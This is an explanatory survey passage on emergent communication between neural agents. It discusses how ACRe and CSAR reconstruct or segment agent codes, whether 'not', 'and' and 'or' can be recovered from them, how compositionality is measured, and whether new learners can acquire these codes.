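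On held-out concepts, the loss grew by another 11 points in the set reference game and 8 in the concept game. For these concepts, ACRe had to apply a rule instead of remembering a message. It may have had too few examples to learn the rule, or the teacher may not follow one. English-speaking children who say "goed" instead of "went" have learned the past-tense rule correctly, and listeners still understand them. But a student network has only received the teacher's messages, so it may fail to interpret a regular form that the teacher never uses.

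These codes show signs of such irregularity. Mu and Goodman found a message for "green and triangle" that shared no token with the message for "triangle". *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* applied its dictionary-building algorithm to a code from the concept game, and one of the resulting entries was "4 7 4", a single unit meaning "green or red". An entry like this might be a fixed expression, like "went", or the algorithm may have failed to split it.

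In the set reference game, a message may also describe details of the particular pictures that both agents see. ACRe builds its messages from the concept alone, so they can't include these details. Mu and Goodman's code can test whether this matters by giving the student a real message from another round about the same concept. Any drop in accuracy would then be due to the pictures, not to a failure of reconstruction. Their published table has no row for this test.

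To tell whether ACRe fails because the agents' codes are irregular or because of its own limits, researchers would need to test it on an artificial code with known rules, much as Korbak and colleagues did with TRE. They could write a perfectly regular code for the same 312 concepts, vary its messages as much as the teacher does, and give ACRe the same number of examples. If ACRe rebuilt the held-out messages almost perfectly, its failures with the agents' codes would probably be due to irregularities in those codes. If it still fell well short, the 42% and 59% would underestimate how regular the agents' codes are.

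### Writing a message and reading one

ACRe translates human formulas into the agents' code. To translate an intercepted message into a formula, a person could use ACRe to calculate how probable the message is under each of the 312 formulas, then pick the formula that makes it most probable, giving extra weight to concepts that come up more often. The student's accuracy doesn't show how well this would work, because ACRe's message can be good enough for the student even if ACRe gives the teacher's actual message a low probability.

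ACRe also wouldn't give people a grammar they could study, because whatever it has learned about "and" is stored in the weights of another neural network. Mu and Goodman described its operations as "not particularly interpretable" and suggested limiting future versions to short, readable programs. A program with a rule such as "put the shape's first token after the colour's" would probably fit the messages less well, but a person could check and use it.

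A better reconstruction score wouldn't solve this problem. Denamganaï proved a general version of this for systems in which one model describes another model's internal state in English and a third model rebuilds the state from the description. If the describing model swapped its words consistently and the rebuilding model swapped them back, the reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, but the description would mislead a person reading it. Likewise, if the teacher, the student and ACRe all swapped tokens a and b throughout, every number in the tables above would stay the same.

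ACRe has an advantage over the systems that Denamganaï studied because it starts from formulas that people already understand. A person can ask for "green and triangle" and get a message that works some of the time, even if they can't read the message.

### Later tests of the same idea

Later researchers have adopted Mu and Goodman's games more readily than their reconstruction method, ACRe. For example, Carmeli and colleagues used the games with several targets, but the five measures of compositionality they used in 2026 did not include ACRe.

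The main criticism of this whole family of methods comes from *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), which objects that reconstruction measures usually take their parts from outside the code and often assume in advance how those parts combine. ACRe largely avoids the second problem, because its networks can combine messages in almost any way. But researchers still decide that "red" and "triangle" are the parts, and a regular code may have others. The paper instead proposes finding the parts by looking for the shortest possible description of the code itself. Those parts would come from the code, but they would still have to be translated into human concepts.

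Other researchers have applied the approach to models that learned from human text. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) takes a language model's vectors for the two parts of a phrase and looks for the function that best predicts its vector for the whole phrase. Like ACRe, it uses the real representations of the parts instead of inventing them. However, it scores the prediction by its distance from the real vector, not by how a student responds to it.

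Lipinski and colleagues tested constructed messages on a student in their 2024 game about number sequences. Their best messages worked well, but two other kinds averaged only about 33% accuracy, which was still above chance. They suspected that the use of some pieces depends on context, just as in English one can pilot a plane but not a car, even though "pilot" roughly means "operate a vehicle". Someone who picks pieces at random from a correct dictionary will break such restrictions without knowing it. ACRe can in principle learn them, because its networks receive both parts before they produce any tokens.

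Researchers can also test a code's parts without writing any messages. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a teacher learned to describe balls so that a student could compare the same property of two balls, such as their elasticity. The researchers then stopped training the teacher and asked a new question, whether ball A's elasticity was greater than ball B's friction. To answer it, a student had to take one property from the first message and a different one from the second. Accuracy was 93.8%, higher than with agents trained from scratch on the new question.

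That teacher's code was unusually orderly because each position in the message mainly encoded one property. In 37 other training runs, both positions mixed the two properties about equally. The student also only had to pick out properties that the messages already contained. The teacher never had to express a new combination, and the task didn't require "not" or "or".

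## Can "not", "and" and "or" be recovered from the messages?

Quine thought that a linguist could find the word for "and" by checking whether people accept a compound sentence only when they accept both of its parts. In 2017, Andreas and Klein tried something similar with two neural networks whose messages were vectors of 64 numbers, and scored each logical operator separately. Mu and Goodman, who worked with tokens, later reported one combined score for "and" and "or" and none for "not".

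### Operators as arithmetic on vectors

Andreas and Klein's teacher saw a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and the student had to pick out the targets in the same scene. Both networks learned to do this almost perfectly without any human language. People had already played the same game and produced 4,170 descriptions of 273 scenes, such as "all the pieces that are not tan arches". Each description came with a logical formula.

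To test whether a vector and a description meant the same thing, Andreas and Klein gave the student the same vector with other scenes and compared the objects it accepted with those that fit the description's formula. When a vector and a human description came from the same scene, they agreed on 92% of the objects in other scenes, but they agreed on every object in every scene only 35% of the time.

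For "not", the researchers collected pairs of vectors in which $f$ matched some formula in every scene and $f'$ matched its negation. They then looked for one matrix $N$, a grid of 64 by 64 numbers, that turns each $f$ into something as close as possible to its $f'$. For "and" and "or", they collected triples in which $f''$ matched the combination of $f$ and $f'$, and fitted a separate matrix $M$ for each operator:

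$$\hat N=\arg\min_N\sum\|Nf-f'\|^2,\qquad \hat M=\arg\min_M\sum\|Mf+Mf'-f''\|^2$$

The same $M$ multiplies both vectors because "red and triangle" means the same as "triangle and red". To test the matrices, the researchers transformed vectors from the test scenes, sent the results to the student and compared its choices with what logic predicts. For example, if $f$ means "red", the student should accept everything that isn't red when given $Nf$. The "literal" baseline in the table predicts that the student will accept only exact copies of the original targets.

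| Operator | Prediction | Single objects | Whole scenes | Complete denotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| not | Literal | 50% | 12% | 3% |
| not | Logic | 97% | 81% | 45% |
| or | Literal | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| or | Logic | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| and | Literal | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| and | Logic | 90% | 56% | 37% |

A single wrong object makes a complete denotation wrong, so the last column is much stricter than the first. "Or" scores slightly higher than "and" on single objects but gets the complete denotation right only half as often, so the mistakes for "and" are concentrated in fewer messages. The 90% for "and" is only nine points above the literal baseline of 81%. That baseline is high because few objects fit an expression like "red and triangle", so predicting that the student will reject nearly everything is usually right.

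These figures describe the most human-like part of the code, because the experiment included only vectors that matched a formula in every sampled scene. Andreas and Klein also don't report holding out any concepts when fitting the matrix. A matrix of this size can map any 64 linearly independent vectors to any 64 targets, so if the examples covered few concepts, some of the success could be memorisation.

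Still, the result for "not" is geometrically simple. In a plot of the vectors, $N$ reflected each one roughly through a central point. Reflection through a point $c$ turns $f$ into $2c-f$, so reflecting twice gives back $f$, just as negating a statement twice in classical logic gives back the original statement.

"Not" might be easier to find than "and" or "or". Consider a simplified student that, like the one in Mu and Goodman's games, multiplies the message's numbers by the picture's and accepts the picture if the products add up to more than zero. Suppose the message for "red" gives red objects a total of 1 and all others −1, and the message for "triangle" does the same for triangles. Multiplying either message by −1 reverses every decision, as "not" should.

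Adding the two messages gives a red triangle a total of 2 and a blue circle −2, but leaves a red circle and a blue triangle at 0. The student must reject those last two objects for "and" but accept them for "or", so all the totals have to shift down for "and" and up for "or". The formula with $M$ has no term for such a shift, although $M$ can have the same effect if all the message vectors share a component. The real student was a more complicated network, so the missing shift is only a possible explanation, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that linear maps don't approximate "and" and "or" well everywhere.

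Andreas and Klein left open what happens when several operators are applied in turn. A demanding test is possible because "red or triangle" is logically equivalent to "not (not red and not triangle)". If the matrices represent "not" and "and", applying them in the order given by that formula should affect the student in the same way as the matrix for "or".

### Ten examples of "not"

The shortage of examples is worse with tokens. ACRe had only eleven plain negations to learn from, one for each colour and shape, or ten if one is kept for testing.

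Mu and Goodman tested whether ten training pairs could be enough by replacing the teacher's messages with the true formulas, so the network only had to learn to put "not" in front. It trained on pairs such as "green" and "not green", then had to negate "red". It failed completely because it had memorised the ten pairs.

A person would guess this rule after two or three examples. The network's failure is partly due to the method, because the network had no built-in preference for copying its input and none of its ten examples required it to produce the token "red". A model with fewer options needs fewer examples. If negation is reflection through a point, a single pair of vectors is enough to calculate the point, since $c=(f+f')/2$. But this works only if the assumption is right, and nobody knows the equivalent assumption for an emergent language made of tokens.

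The untested "not" network also affects ACRe's results for the other operators. Of the 290 concepts that contain "and" or "or", 205 also contain at least one "not", as in "red and not triangle". To build a message for this example, ACRe first negates "triangle", which it has practised, and then combines the result with "red", a combination that may be new. A good score on such concepts shows that the "and" network can generalise, but it doesn't show that the "not" network can.

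### A student that understands only "green"

ACRe had to reconstruct, among other messages, a teacher's message for "green and triangle". The teacher's message for "yellow and triangle" joined tokens from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", much as English joins the two words. But its message for "green and triangle" reused tokens from its message for "green" and none from its message for "triangle".

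The teacher might have expressed the shape another way, such as with a synonym or a particular arrangement of the "green" tokens, or it might have left the shape out. The student's accuracy is weak evidence for either explanation, because a student can ignore half of the concept and still do well.

To make the games hard, Mu and Goodman chose distractors for "and" concepts in three equal groups. For "green and triangle", a third are green but not triangles, a third are triangles but not green, and a third are neither. A student that takes the message to mean just "green" accepts all 10 targets correctly. On average, it also accepts the 3.3 green distractors by mistake and correctly rejects the other 6.7. Its accuracy is therefore

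$$\frac{10+6.7}{20}\approx 83\%.$$

For "or", they divided the targets in the same way: a third fit only the left side, a third only the right side, and a third both. The cost of other misunderstandings follows from these proportions:

| Concept | What the student understands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| green and triangle | green | 83% |
| green and triangle | green or triangle | 67% |
| green or triangle | green | 83% |
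| green or triangle | green and triangle | 67% |
| green and not triangle | green | 83% |
| green and not triangle | green and triangle | 33% |
| not green | green | 0% |

Ignoring one part of a concept does half as much harm as confusing "and" with "or". Missing a "not" that covers the whole concept does severe harm. When "not" applies to only one part, leaving that part out does much less harm than including it with the "not" wrong.

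Mu and Goodman noticed that their agents often took this shortcut, getting stuck at about 83% because they used colour and ignored shape. The researchers reduced the problem by adding some randomness to the teacher's choice of tokens during training, which made it try messages it would otherwise have neglected.

On concepts held out from ACRe in the concept game, the student was 84% accurate with the teacher's real messages and 70% accurate with ACRe's reconstructions. A code that perfectly conveyed only one half of each colour-and-shape combination would do about as well as the real messages. The agents probably made a mixture of mistakes, but we can't rule out such a code from the average accuracy alone.

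Separate scores for each kind of distractor would be much more informative. If the student rejects green squares as reliably as blue triangles, the message for "green and triangle" must convey both parts. If it accepts green squares, the message does not convey the shape. Separate scores would also show whether ACRe loses information that the teacher's message contained.

### "Not red" or five other colours?

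Even if the student never makes a mistake, its choices may not show which translation the teacher meant. ShapeWorld's six colours are red, blue, green, yellow, white and gray, so "not red" describes exactly the same objects as "blue or green or yellow or white or gray". The student accepts the same pictures under either translation.

Message length doesn't settle the question either. A message can have five tokens, which is just enough to list the five other colours if the code leaves out "or". Listing the four other shapes for "not triangle" would take even fewer.

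At the other extreme, Mu and Goodman found that a teacher in the set reference game sometimes sent no tokens for "not red". An empty message works as well as any other if both agents have learned what it means. But it can't contain a token for "not", and a rule that built it from the message for "red" would have to delete every token.

A purple triangle is "not red" but isn't on the list of five colours, so it could help show which of the two the message means. This test is less decisive than the one in the toy world of four objects, where a green circle separated "not red" from "blue". The trained student has never seen purple, and its answer may depend on how close purple is to red or blue in its visual network. It could reject the triangle because purple looks like red, even if the message means "not red".

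The messages for related concepts are better evidence. If one rule turns "red" into "not red", "blue" into "not blue" and "triangle" into "not triangle", including cases that the rule wasn't fitted to, then negation is a real pattern in the code. But a code that only lists what belongs to each concept could also follow such a rule. Suppose that a message has one number for each of six colours, 1 if the colour belongs to the concept and −1 if it doesn't. Multiplying the message for "red" by −1 gives the list of the other five colours, and the same operation negates every other concept, even though no part of any message means "not".

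Equivalent formulas cause a related problem for ACRe because they are built from different parts. "Not red and not blue" picks out the same objects as "not (red or blue)" and "green or yellow or white or gray". Mu and Goodman kept one formula from each equivalent group, so ACRe has to build the message from "not red" and "not blue" with its "and" network. If the teacher's code follows one of the other formulas, ACRe may have trouble building the message even though the code is systematic.

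### Is "not" part of the colour word?

The dictionary that CSAR built for a code from the concept game, in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, starts with the most informative entries. Four of the first eight join "not" to a colour. Here they are beside the first entry for each colour alone:

| Colour | Colour alone | "Not" plus the colour |
|---|---|---|
| gray | 28 3 | 3 6 |
| blue | 3 31 3 | 7 7 |
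| yellow | 12 28 | 4 5 |
| red | 5 28 | 6 6 |

No token occurs in all four negated forms, so no token is an obvious "not". Only the form for "not gray" shares a token with the form for its colour, "gray". The list has entries for "not" alone, but the first is about sixty places down. The top hundred entries include five different forms for "not" alone, five for "or" alone and two for "and" alone.

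If the code had one regular token for "not", CSAR should have found it early, because the token would occur in a large share of messages and always mean the same thing. The late, scattered entries therefore suggest that the agents fused "not" with colours, but the algorithm could also have produced these entries in several ways.

CSAR receives each concept as an unordered set of meanings. "Green and not triangle" and "triangle and not green" both become {and, green, not, triangle}. So does "not green and not triangle", because a set can't contain "not" twice. The algorithm therefore can't determine which parts "not" applies to, even if the messages make it clear. Concepts that negate a single colour don't have this ambiguity, so they give the clearest evidence of fusion.

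CSAR also searches only for unbroken runs of tokens, so it would miss a code that expressed "not" through a pattern, such as repeating a token. The forms "7 7" and "6 6" could be examples of this. In another code, from the set reference game, "20 20" means "not blue" and "23 23" means "not gray", but doubling can't be that code's general sign of negation because "4 4" means "white" and "21 21" means "circle".

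A search for unbroken pieces can miss a lot in human languages. In "sang", for example, the vowel that marks the past tense interrupts the root. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* tried two segmentation tools on samples of verb forms from Spanish, which mostly adds endings, and Arabic, which often changes the pattern of vowels inside a root. At least one tool found meaningful pieces in up to 76% of the Spanish samples, but in at most 8% of the Arabic ones. Like CSAR, both tools could only find pieces made of neighbouring symbols.

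The same study makes fusion seem plausible. It gave agents one attribute with 42 values, to stand in for verb roots, and two small attributes with two and three values, to stand in for tense and person. In six of the eight codes, the two small attributes fused more than any other pair. Codes rarely fused a root with a grammatical attribute, the way English "went" fuses "go" with the past tense.

The likely reason is the number of forms that agents have to learn. The two small attributes require 2 + 3 = 5 forms if they are separate and 2 × 3 = 6 if they are fused. Fusing 42 roots with a two-way choice would raise the number from 44 to 84. "Not gray" combines a content word with a logical one, so it looks more like "went" than like the "s" in "walks". But ShapeWorld has only six colours. A separate "not" would make seven forms, and fusing it with every colour would make twelve, which isn't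 many more for a network to learn.

Testing CSAR on an artificial code with a known "not" would help decide between the explanations. Boldt and Mortensen tested it on many artificial languages, but those languages described objects by their attributes and had no logical words. If CSAR also fused "not" with the colours in a code that expressed them separately, its entries for the agents' code would be very weak evidence of how the agents express "not".

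### Why a code can do without "and"

A token for "and" is hard to find partly because many codes don't need one. The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld proved that if the whole task is to recover one object from a fixed set, the receiver in an optimal code interprets a sequence of symbols by conjunction. *Paying Attention to Function Words* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) summarises this result. Each symbol rules out some objects, and the answer is whatever remains. "Red" rules out the blue objects and "triangle" rules out the circles, so no third word has to connect them.

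Steinert-Threlkeld argues in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* that the assumptions behind many earlier experiments guarantee this trivial kind of composition. Such codes contain content words but no function words, such as "and", "not" and "the".

Games about sets give agents a reason to express "or" and "not", but the agents might still treat each concept as one item on a fixed list of 312. One token could narrow the list to negated concepts and another to concepts involving red. Together they would identify "not red", but the first token would only label a group of concepts. To find out whether it is a real operator, researchers would have to test it on concepts outside the list, such as "not (red or triangle or white)".

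Steinert-Threlkeld's alternative is a game in which the right answer depends on comparing the objects in a scene. Every scene has new objects that differ in properties such as size and shade, and each object has the most or least of at least one property. The teacher sends two symbols, and an efficient code could use one for the property and the other for "most" or "least". The second symbol would work like a function word because it changes how the student uses the property.

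With two properties, agents with a basic student network were right 98.5% of the time, but they hadn't developed this code. Their messages for the largest and the smallest object differed in both symbols, so neither symbol stood for size. A second kind of student used the first symbol to choose one property and then looked only at that property. Agents with this student were right 96.4% of the time, and they did use one symbol for the property and the other for the direction. Accuracy therefore didn't show which pair of agents had a function word. With three properties, both kinds of student were right only about 70% to 73% of the time.

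Even when a code seems to combine words, the student may not combine their meanings. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of a professor who wears a dress or a suit, either red or blue. One sender signals the type of clothing and another signals the colour. In standard models, the receiver, who plays the student's role, learns a separate response to each complete pair of signals. If it loses the information about the colour, it also loses the information about the clothing. A person who understood only "dress" would still know that the professor wasn't wearing a suit.

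Freeborn solves this with receivers that also learn from the separate signals. The problem mainly affects simple learners that keep a tally for every whole message. Neural networks may avoid it because they use the same weights for many messages. Translators can still test for it by replacing the token for "triangle" in "red triangle" with an unfamiliar one. A student that understands the parts should continue to favour red objects.

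### Games that reward a "not"

Agents develop a word for "not" when a game makes it valuable enough and supplies part of what the word requires. In *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World*, Steinert-Threlkeld (2016) designed a game in which every situation has an opposite, such as danger and safety. With eight situations, for example, the agents have four ordinary symbols and a fifth reserved for negation. To report safety, the sender can use the negation symbol followed by its symbol for danger. The receiver interprets the second symbol, then switches to the opposite situation.

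Agents that never used negation could name only half the situations, so their success rate couldn't exceed 50%. Steinert-Threlkeld used very simple learners that repeat choices in proportion to their past rewards. After 10,000 rounds, their success rates ranged from 85% in the smallest games to 61% with 16 situations. In another version, agents chose the special symbol's meaning from a short list of functions. They had no difficulty learning it once they knew the ordinary symbols.

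*Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts, 2020) removed the reserved symbol. In its Learned Negation Game, the agents have to agree on which of their symbols means "not". Its Combined Negation Game also lets agents decide whether the symbol negates the other symbol, names a situation by itself or does nothing. The table gives the average success rate at the best point in each run.

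| Game | Situations | Agents | Simple learners | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 8 | 2 | 93.1% | 84.9% |
| Learned | 8 | 5 | 93.5% | 87.2% |
| Learned | 16 | 2 | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| Learned | 16 | 5 | 83.5% | 76.2% |
| Combined | 8 | 2 | 84.4% | 80.9% |
| Combined | 8 | 5 | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| Combined | 16 | 2 | 77.7% | 67.0% |
| Combined | 16 | 5 | 67.1% | 56.7% |

In the Learned game, every average is well above the 50% that agents could reach without negation. The Combined game is harder to interpret because its rules seem to let agents use all their symbols as ordinary names. With 16 situations, that would give them nine names and a success rate of 56.3%. With eight situations, the rate would be 62.5%. On average, the neural networks in groups of five barely beat these rates, so those two averages are weak evidence of negation. But in the hardest setting, the best group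 reached 83.8%, which it couldn't have done by naming alone.

Todd and colleagues gave their agents a lot of help. They supplied the pairing of opposites and a built-in procedure for switching between them, so the agents only had to learn when to use the procedure and what to call it. The grammar was also fixed, so a message had two symbols if it contained a negation and one if it didn't. Most importantly, there were too few symbols to give every situation its own name. Mu and Goodman's agents did not have this constraint, because they had far more possible messages than concepts.

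But scarcity alone isn't enough. When Mu and Goodman cut the code to three tokens and three positions, leaving only 27 possible messages, agents in the concept game often failed to learn anything. They had no ready-made operation for saying more with fewer symbols.

The "not" in these games is also simpler than the one in "not red". It leads from one situation to exactly one other, as "unsafe" leads from safety to danger, whereas "not red" leads from one colour to five others. Steinert-Threlkeld's game doesn't require the opposite of an opposite to be the original situation, because the agents can't send a double negation. So the experiments show that agents can agree on a word for an operation they already have, but not that they can invent logical negation.

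Building up the operators gradually may help. *Using Logic to Evolve More Logic* (LaCroix, 2019) models agents that combine simple games they have already learned into more complex ones, with logical operations as the example. Agents that had "not" and "and" could combine them to form "or".

### Which problems could a better experiment solve?

The shortage of negations is a problem with the data, and the easiest to fix. Adding sizes, textures and positions to the pictures would give ACRe dozens of examples of "not" instead of ten. More colours would also make it harder for a teacher to replace "not red" with a list of the other colours, since the list would no longer fit into five tokens.

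Other obstacles come from the methods. ACRe's networks are so flexible that they memorise instead of finding the rule a person would see, CSAR discards what "not" applies to, and average accuracy doesn't show when half a concept is lost. Researchers could correct these problems without training new agents by restricting the possible rules, keeping each formula's structure and scoring each kind of distractor separately.

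Any irregularities that remained after that would belong to the language itself. The agents may use unrelated messages for "gray" and "not gray". A correct translation would then need a separate entry for each, and translators would find a "not" only if the agents played a different game. The message for "green and triangle" could also be irregular, or it could omit the shape. If it omitted the shape, the agents would have failed to communicate it, and no translation could recover it.

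In a world with only six colours, "not red" and "any of the other five colours" are logically equivalent, so neither more games nor a better algorithm can distinguish them by what the student accepts. Both translations predict the student's choices in that world equally well. Their predictions differ once the agents meet a seventh colour, and which translation is correct then depends on how the networks respond to a colour they have never seen.

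## Can a new student learn the teacher's language?

The student that received ACRe's reconstructions had developed the code with the teacher while the two networks trained together. A new student starts after the teacher and its code are fixed, so it has to learn from examples what the messages mean. A human interpreter would be in the same position, so a new student's success is better evidence than the original student's of whether outsiders can learn a code.

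### How the original student can mislead

The original student can even be worse than a newcomer at understanding its own teacher. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed this by splitting the agents' loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=H(X\mid M)+\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\big)$$

The first part is an ideal student's remaining uncertainty about the object $X$ after reading the message $M$. This student interprets messages by Bayes' rule, like the listener in Andreas and colleagues' belief criterion. The second part is the distance between the ideal student's belief $\rho^*$ and the real student's belief $\rho$. Suppose the teacher has a different message for every object, but the real student gives the right object a probability of 50%. The first part is then 0 and the second is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the whole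 loss comes from the real student's misreading.

To estimate the two parts, Rita and colleagues stopped training both agents and trained a new student on the teacher's messages until it stopped improving. The new student's loss estimates the first part, and the original student's extra loss estimates the second. Their agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects. The teacher's messages soon became unambiguous, even for objects outside the training set. But as training continued, the original student became worse at interpreting messages about those objects while improving on familiar ones. An unusual message, such as one of ACRe's, may therefore contain the right information even if the original student misunderstands it.

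Some tests, which Peters and colleagues call ease and transfer learning in their survey, require new students to use a finished code for a task that the original pair never trained on. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) also adds noise to the messages. These tests are useful for studying translation because an interpreter may want to use the code for something other than the agents' game.

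A new network is an imperfect substitute for a person. It usually sees thousands of messages with the right answers, and Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, note that networks have enough capacity to memorise even unstructured codes. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) adds that people take turns speaking and listening, which most of these agents don't. But people have some advantages over a new network, since they already know what colours and shapes are and can take notes or use a program like CSAR.

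### Which codes do newcomers learn fastest?

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues trained new students on a range of codes. The teacher saw an object with two to four attributes, each with four to 100 possible values, and the student had to reconstruct the object from the message. A tenth of the possible objects didn't appear in training.

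The researchers measured compositionality with topographic similarity and two new scores. One of these, positional disentanglement, checks whether each position in the message carries information about only one attribute:

$$\text{posdis}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

$L$ is the number of positions, and $s_j$ is the token in position $j$. The formula takes the token's mutual information with the attribute it reveals most about, $a_1^j$, subtracts its mutual information with the runner-up, $a_2^j$, and divides the difference by the token's entropy. A code that always puts the colour first and the shape second scores 1. The other new score counts how often each token occurs and ignores its position, so it suits codes in which order doesn't matter.

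Chaabouni and colleagues compared codes within each of 141 combinations of object type, message length and alphabet size. Compositionality was significantly correlated with accuracy on new objects in only four of them. This test could easily miss a moderate correlation, because most combinations had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the level they used. But they also found no clear link in a combination with many successful runs, where codes that were over 98% accurate on new objects had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

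Two codes from that combination show what the score means for a reader. Both were more than 99% accurate on new objects, which had two attributes. In the first code, which scored 0.70, the student could identify one attribute 89% of the time from the third token alone, and the other 68% of the time from the second token alone. In the second code, which scored 0.05, the student could not identify either attribute from any single token more than 8% of the time. A person could learn much of the first code token by token, but that approach would fail with the second.

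Next, the researchers selected codes that were at least 80% accurate on new objects, stopped training the teachers and trained new students from scratch. The table shows how strongly the positional score correlated with the new students' results, for objects with two attributes and messages of three tokens.

| New student's network | Correlation with learning speed | Correlation with accuracy on new objects |
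|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Same design, a tenth as many units | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Different design | 0.35 | 0.50 |

More compositional codes were therefore easier to learn, even for networks unlike the original student. The third network's correlations were often higher with other message lengths and alphabets. But with twelve-token messages, the correlations were weak or absent for all three networks.

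### Replacing the student during training

If new students learn compositional codes more easily, regularly introducing new students might push the teacher towards such a code. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested this with 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. To measure how easy a code was to teach, they stopped training the teacher, trained 30 new students for 1,000 steps and tracked their success.

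They then trained some teachers with a new student every 6,000 steps and others with the same student for all 300,000 steps. Both groups ended with a success rate of about 97%. Replacing the student made the codes easier to teach and raised their average topographic similarity to 0.59. With a single student, the average fell to 0.51, and the codes became harder to teach as training went on. The difference in similarity is small, but it's averaged over 1,000 repetitions. One of the better codes from the first group scored 0.97. Its first token gave the colour and its second gave the shape, and only the message for the yellow circle was irregular.

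Li and Bowling also gave the teacher ten students and replaced them one at a time. Topographic similarity stayed around 0.56, although they had expected a group to work even better. Replacing all ten at once raised it to 0.59. They think the disruption itself matters because, when every student is new, success drops to the level of guessing and the teacher gets little reward for its old messages. A bonus for varied messages then has more influence on training, so the teacher may move to a code that new students learn faster.

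Rita and colleagues replaced the student after every adjustment to the teacher and stopped training each new student before it could overfit, or get better at familiar objects at the expense of unfamiliar ones. New students' accuracy on unfamiliar objects rose from 58% to 95%, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. The method also improved accuracy in games with photographs, but that improvement was not linked to topographic similarity.

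Iterated learning replaces the teacher too. The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a new teacher briefly studies the previous teacher's messages, and a new student then learns from the new teacher. The two play the game together, which removes ambiguous messages. The researchers then record the teacher's messages for the next teacher to study.

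The new teacher must study for only a short time. A network picks up a code's patterns before it memorises the exceptions, so its version of an irregular code is at first more regular than the original. Stopping then passes on the more regular version. After 80 generations, topographic similarity was about 0.94 when teachers studied for 2,000 steps. It was only 0.20 with 100 steps, which were too few to learn the old code, and 0.84 with 8,000 steps, which gave the network time to learn more of the exceptions.

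Ren and colleagues also kept eight of their 64 objects out of training. Agents were 85% accurate on these objects when both teacher and student were replaced, 60% when only the teacher was, 9% when only the student was, and 14% when neither was. Across many runs, accuracy on unseen objects correlated at 0.93 with topographic similarity.

Pressure to communicate efficiently doesn't seem to be a substitute for introducing new learners. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* tested this pressure with a "lazy" teacher and an "impatient" student, and none of the resulting codes was compositional. But neither replacing agents nor teaching them single concepts first can make a finished code easier to translate.

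### Does compositionality matter if agents can do without it?

Some researchers have concluded from results like Chaabouni and colleagues' that compositionality is overrated. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, argued that how easy a code is to learn depends on the task. They wrote two codes for objects with two attributes, each numbered up to 31. For an object with colour 5 and shape 3, the compositional code sends "5 3". The other code sends the difference and the sum, "2 8", and numbers outside the range wrap around. New students learned each code for two tasks. Each table cell gives the number of passes through the training data a student needed, followed by its accuracy on new objects.

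| Code | Task: report both attributes | Task: report the difference and sum |
|---|---|---|
| One token per attribute | 5.3 passes, 97% | 20.1 passes, 6% |
| Difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 8% | 5.5 passes, 97% |

Each code was easy to learn only when its tokens matched the answers. Kharitonov and Baroni suggested that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for properties such as fast learning. This is a good argument for codes that only agents will use. But a person translating a message about an object usually wants to know its colour and shape, and the compositional code was far easier to learn for that task.

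Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, argued that the earlier tests on new objects were too easy. Chaabouni and colleagues' agents trained on 90% of all combinations, so they had seen each attribute value in many different objects. Auersperger and Pecina used the same game but let one value appear in only three training examples, then tested the agents on the other 196 objects with that value. Agents with the original design were 91% accurate on ordinary new objects but 0% on objects with the rare value. Agents with a design that had done well on similar problems reached 98% on ordinary new objects and 42% on objects with the rare value. Their codes had an average positional score of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for the original design.

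Every run that succeeded with the rare value had a code that scored high on positional disentanglement or topographic similarity. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation, though not sufficient. However, their new design changed both the code and the networks. A student with the original design was only 44% accurate on the rare value even when given a handwritten compositional code, compared with 100% for the new design. So the original agents may have failed partly because of their networks, and the experiment doesn't prove that a less compositional code could never work. Still, the rare-value test is closer to an interpreter's situation, since someone learning an unfamiliar language will have seen many of its words only a few times.

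There are also several possible reasons why Chaabouni and colleagues didn't find a correlation. Galke and Raviv describe a 2022 reanalysis by Conklin and Smith, which found that topographic similarity had hidden the codes' structure because it penalises synonyms. Once they accounted for variation, compositional structure emerged reliably and helped agents generalise. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that regular codes generalise better early in training, but the link disappears once the codes are regular enough. Chaabouni and colleagues compared only agents that had finished training successfully, so they may have missed this link. Rita and colleagues found a strong correlation when they varied how long each student trained, and suggest that the usual way of training produces codes too similar to reveal it.

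Compositionality therefore probably helps agents more than the 2020 results suggested. But even if some of the codes that seem unstructured have a regularity that networks can use, people may not be able to find it.

### Can people learn these codes?

Structure helps people learn artificial languages. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) compared how people, small networks and a large language model learned languages with different amounts of structure. Both people and networks generalised better from more structured languages. More recently, people and large language models have developed structured languages together by taking turns naming objects. But those models had already learned from human text, so these languages don't show whether people could learn a code that networks had invented by themselves.

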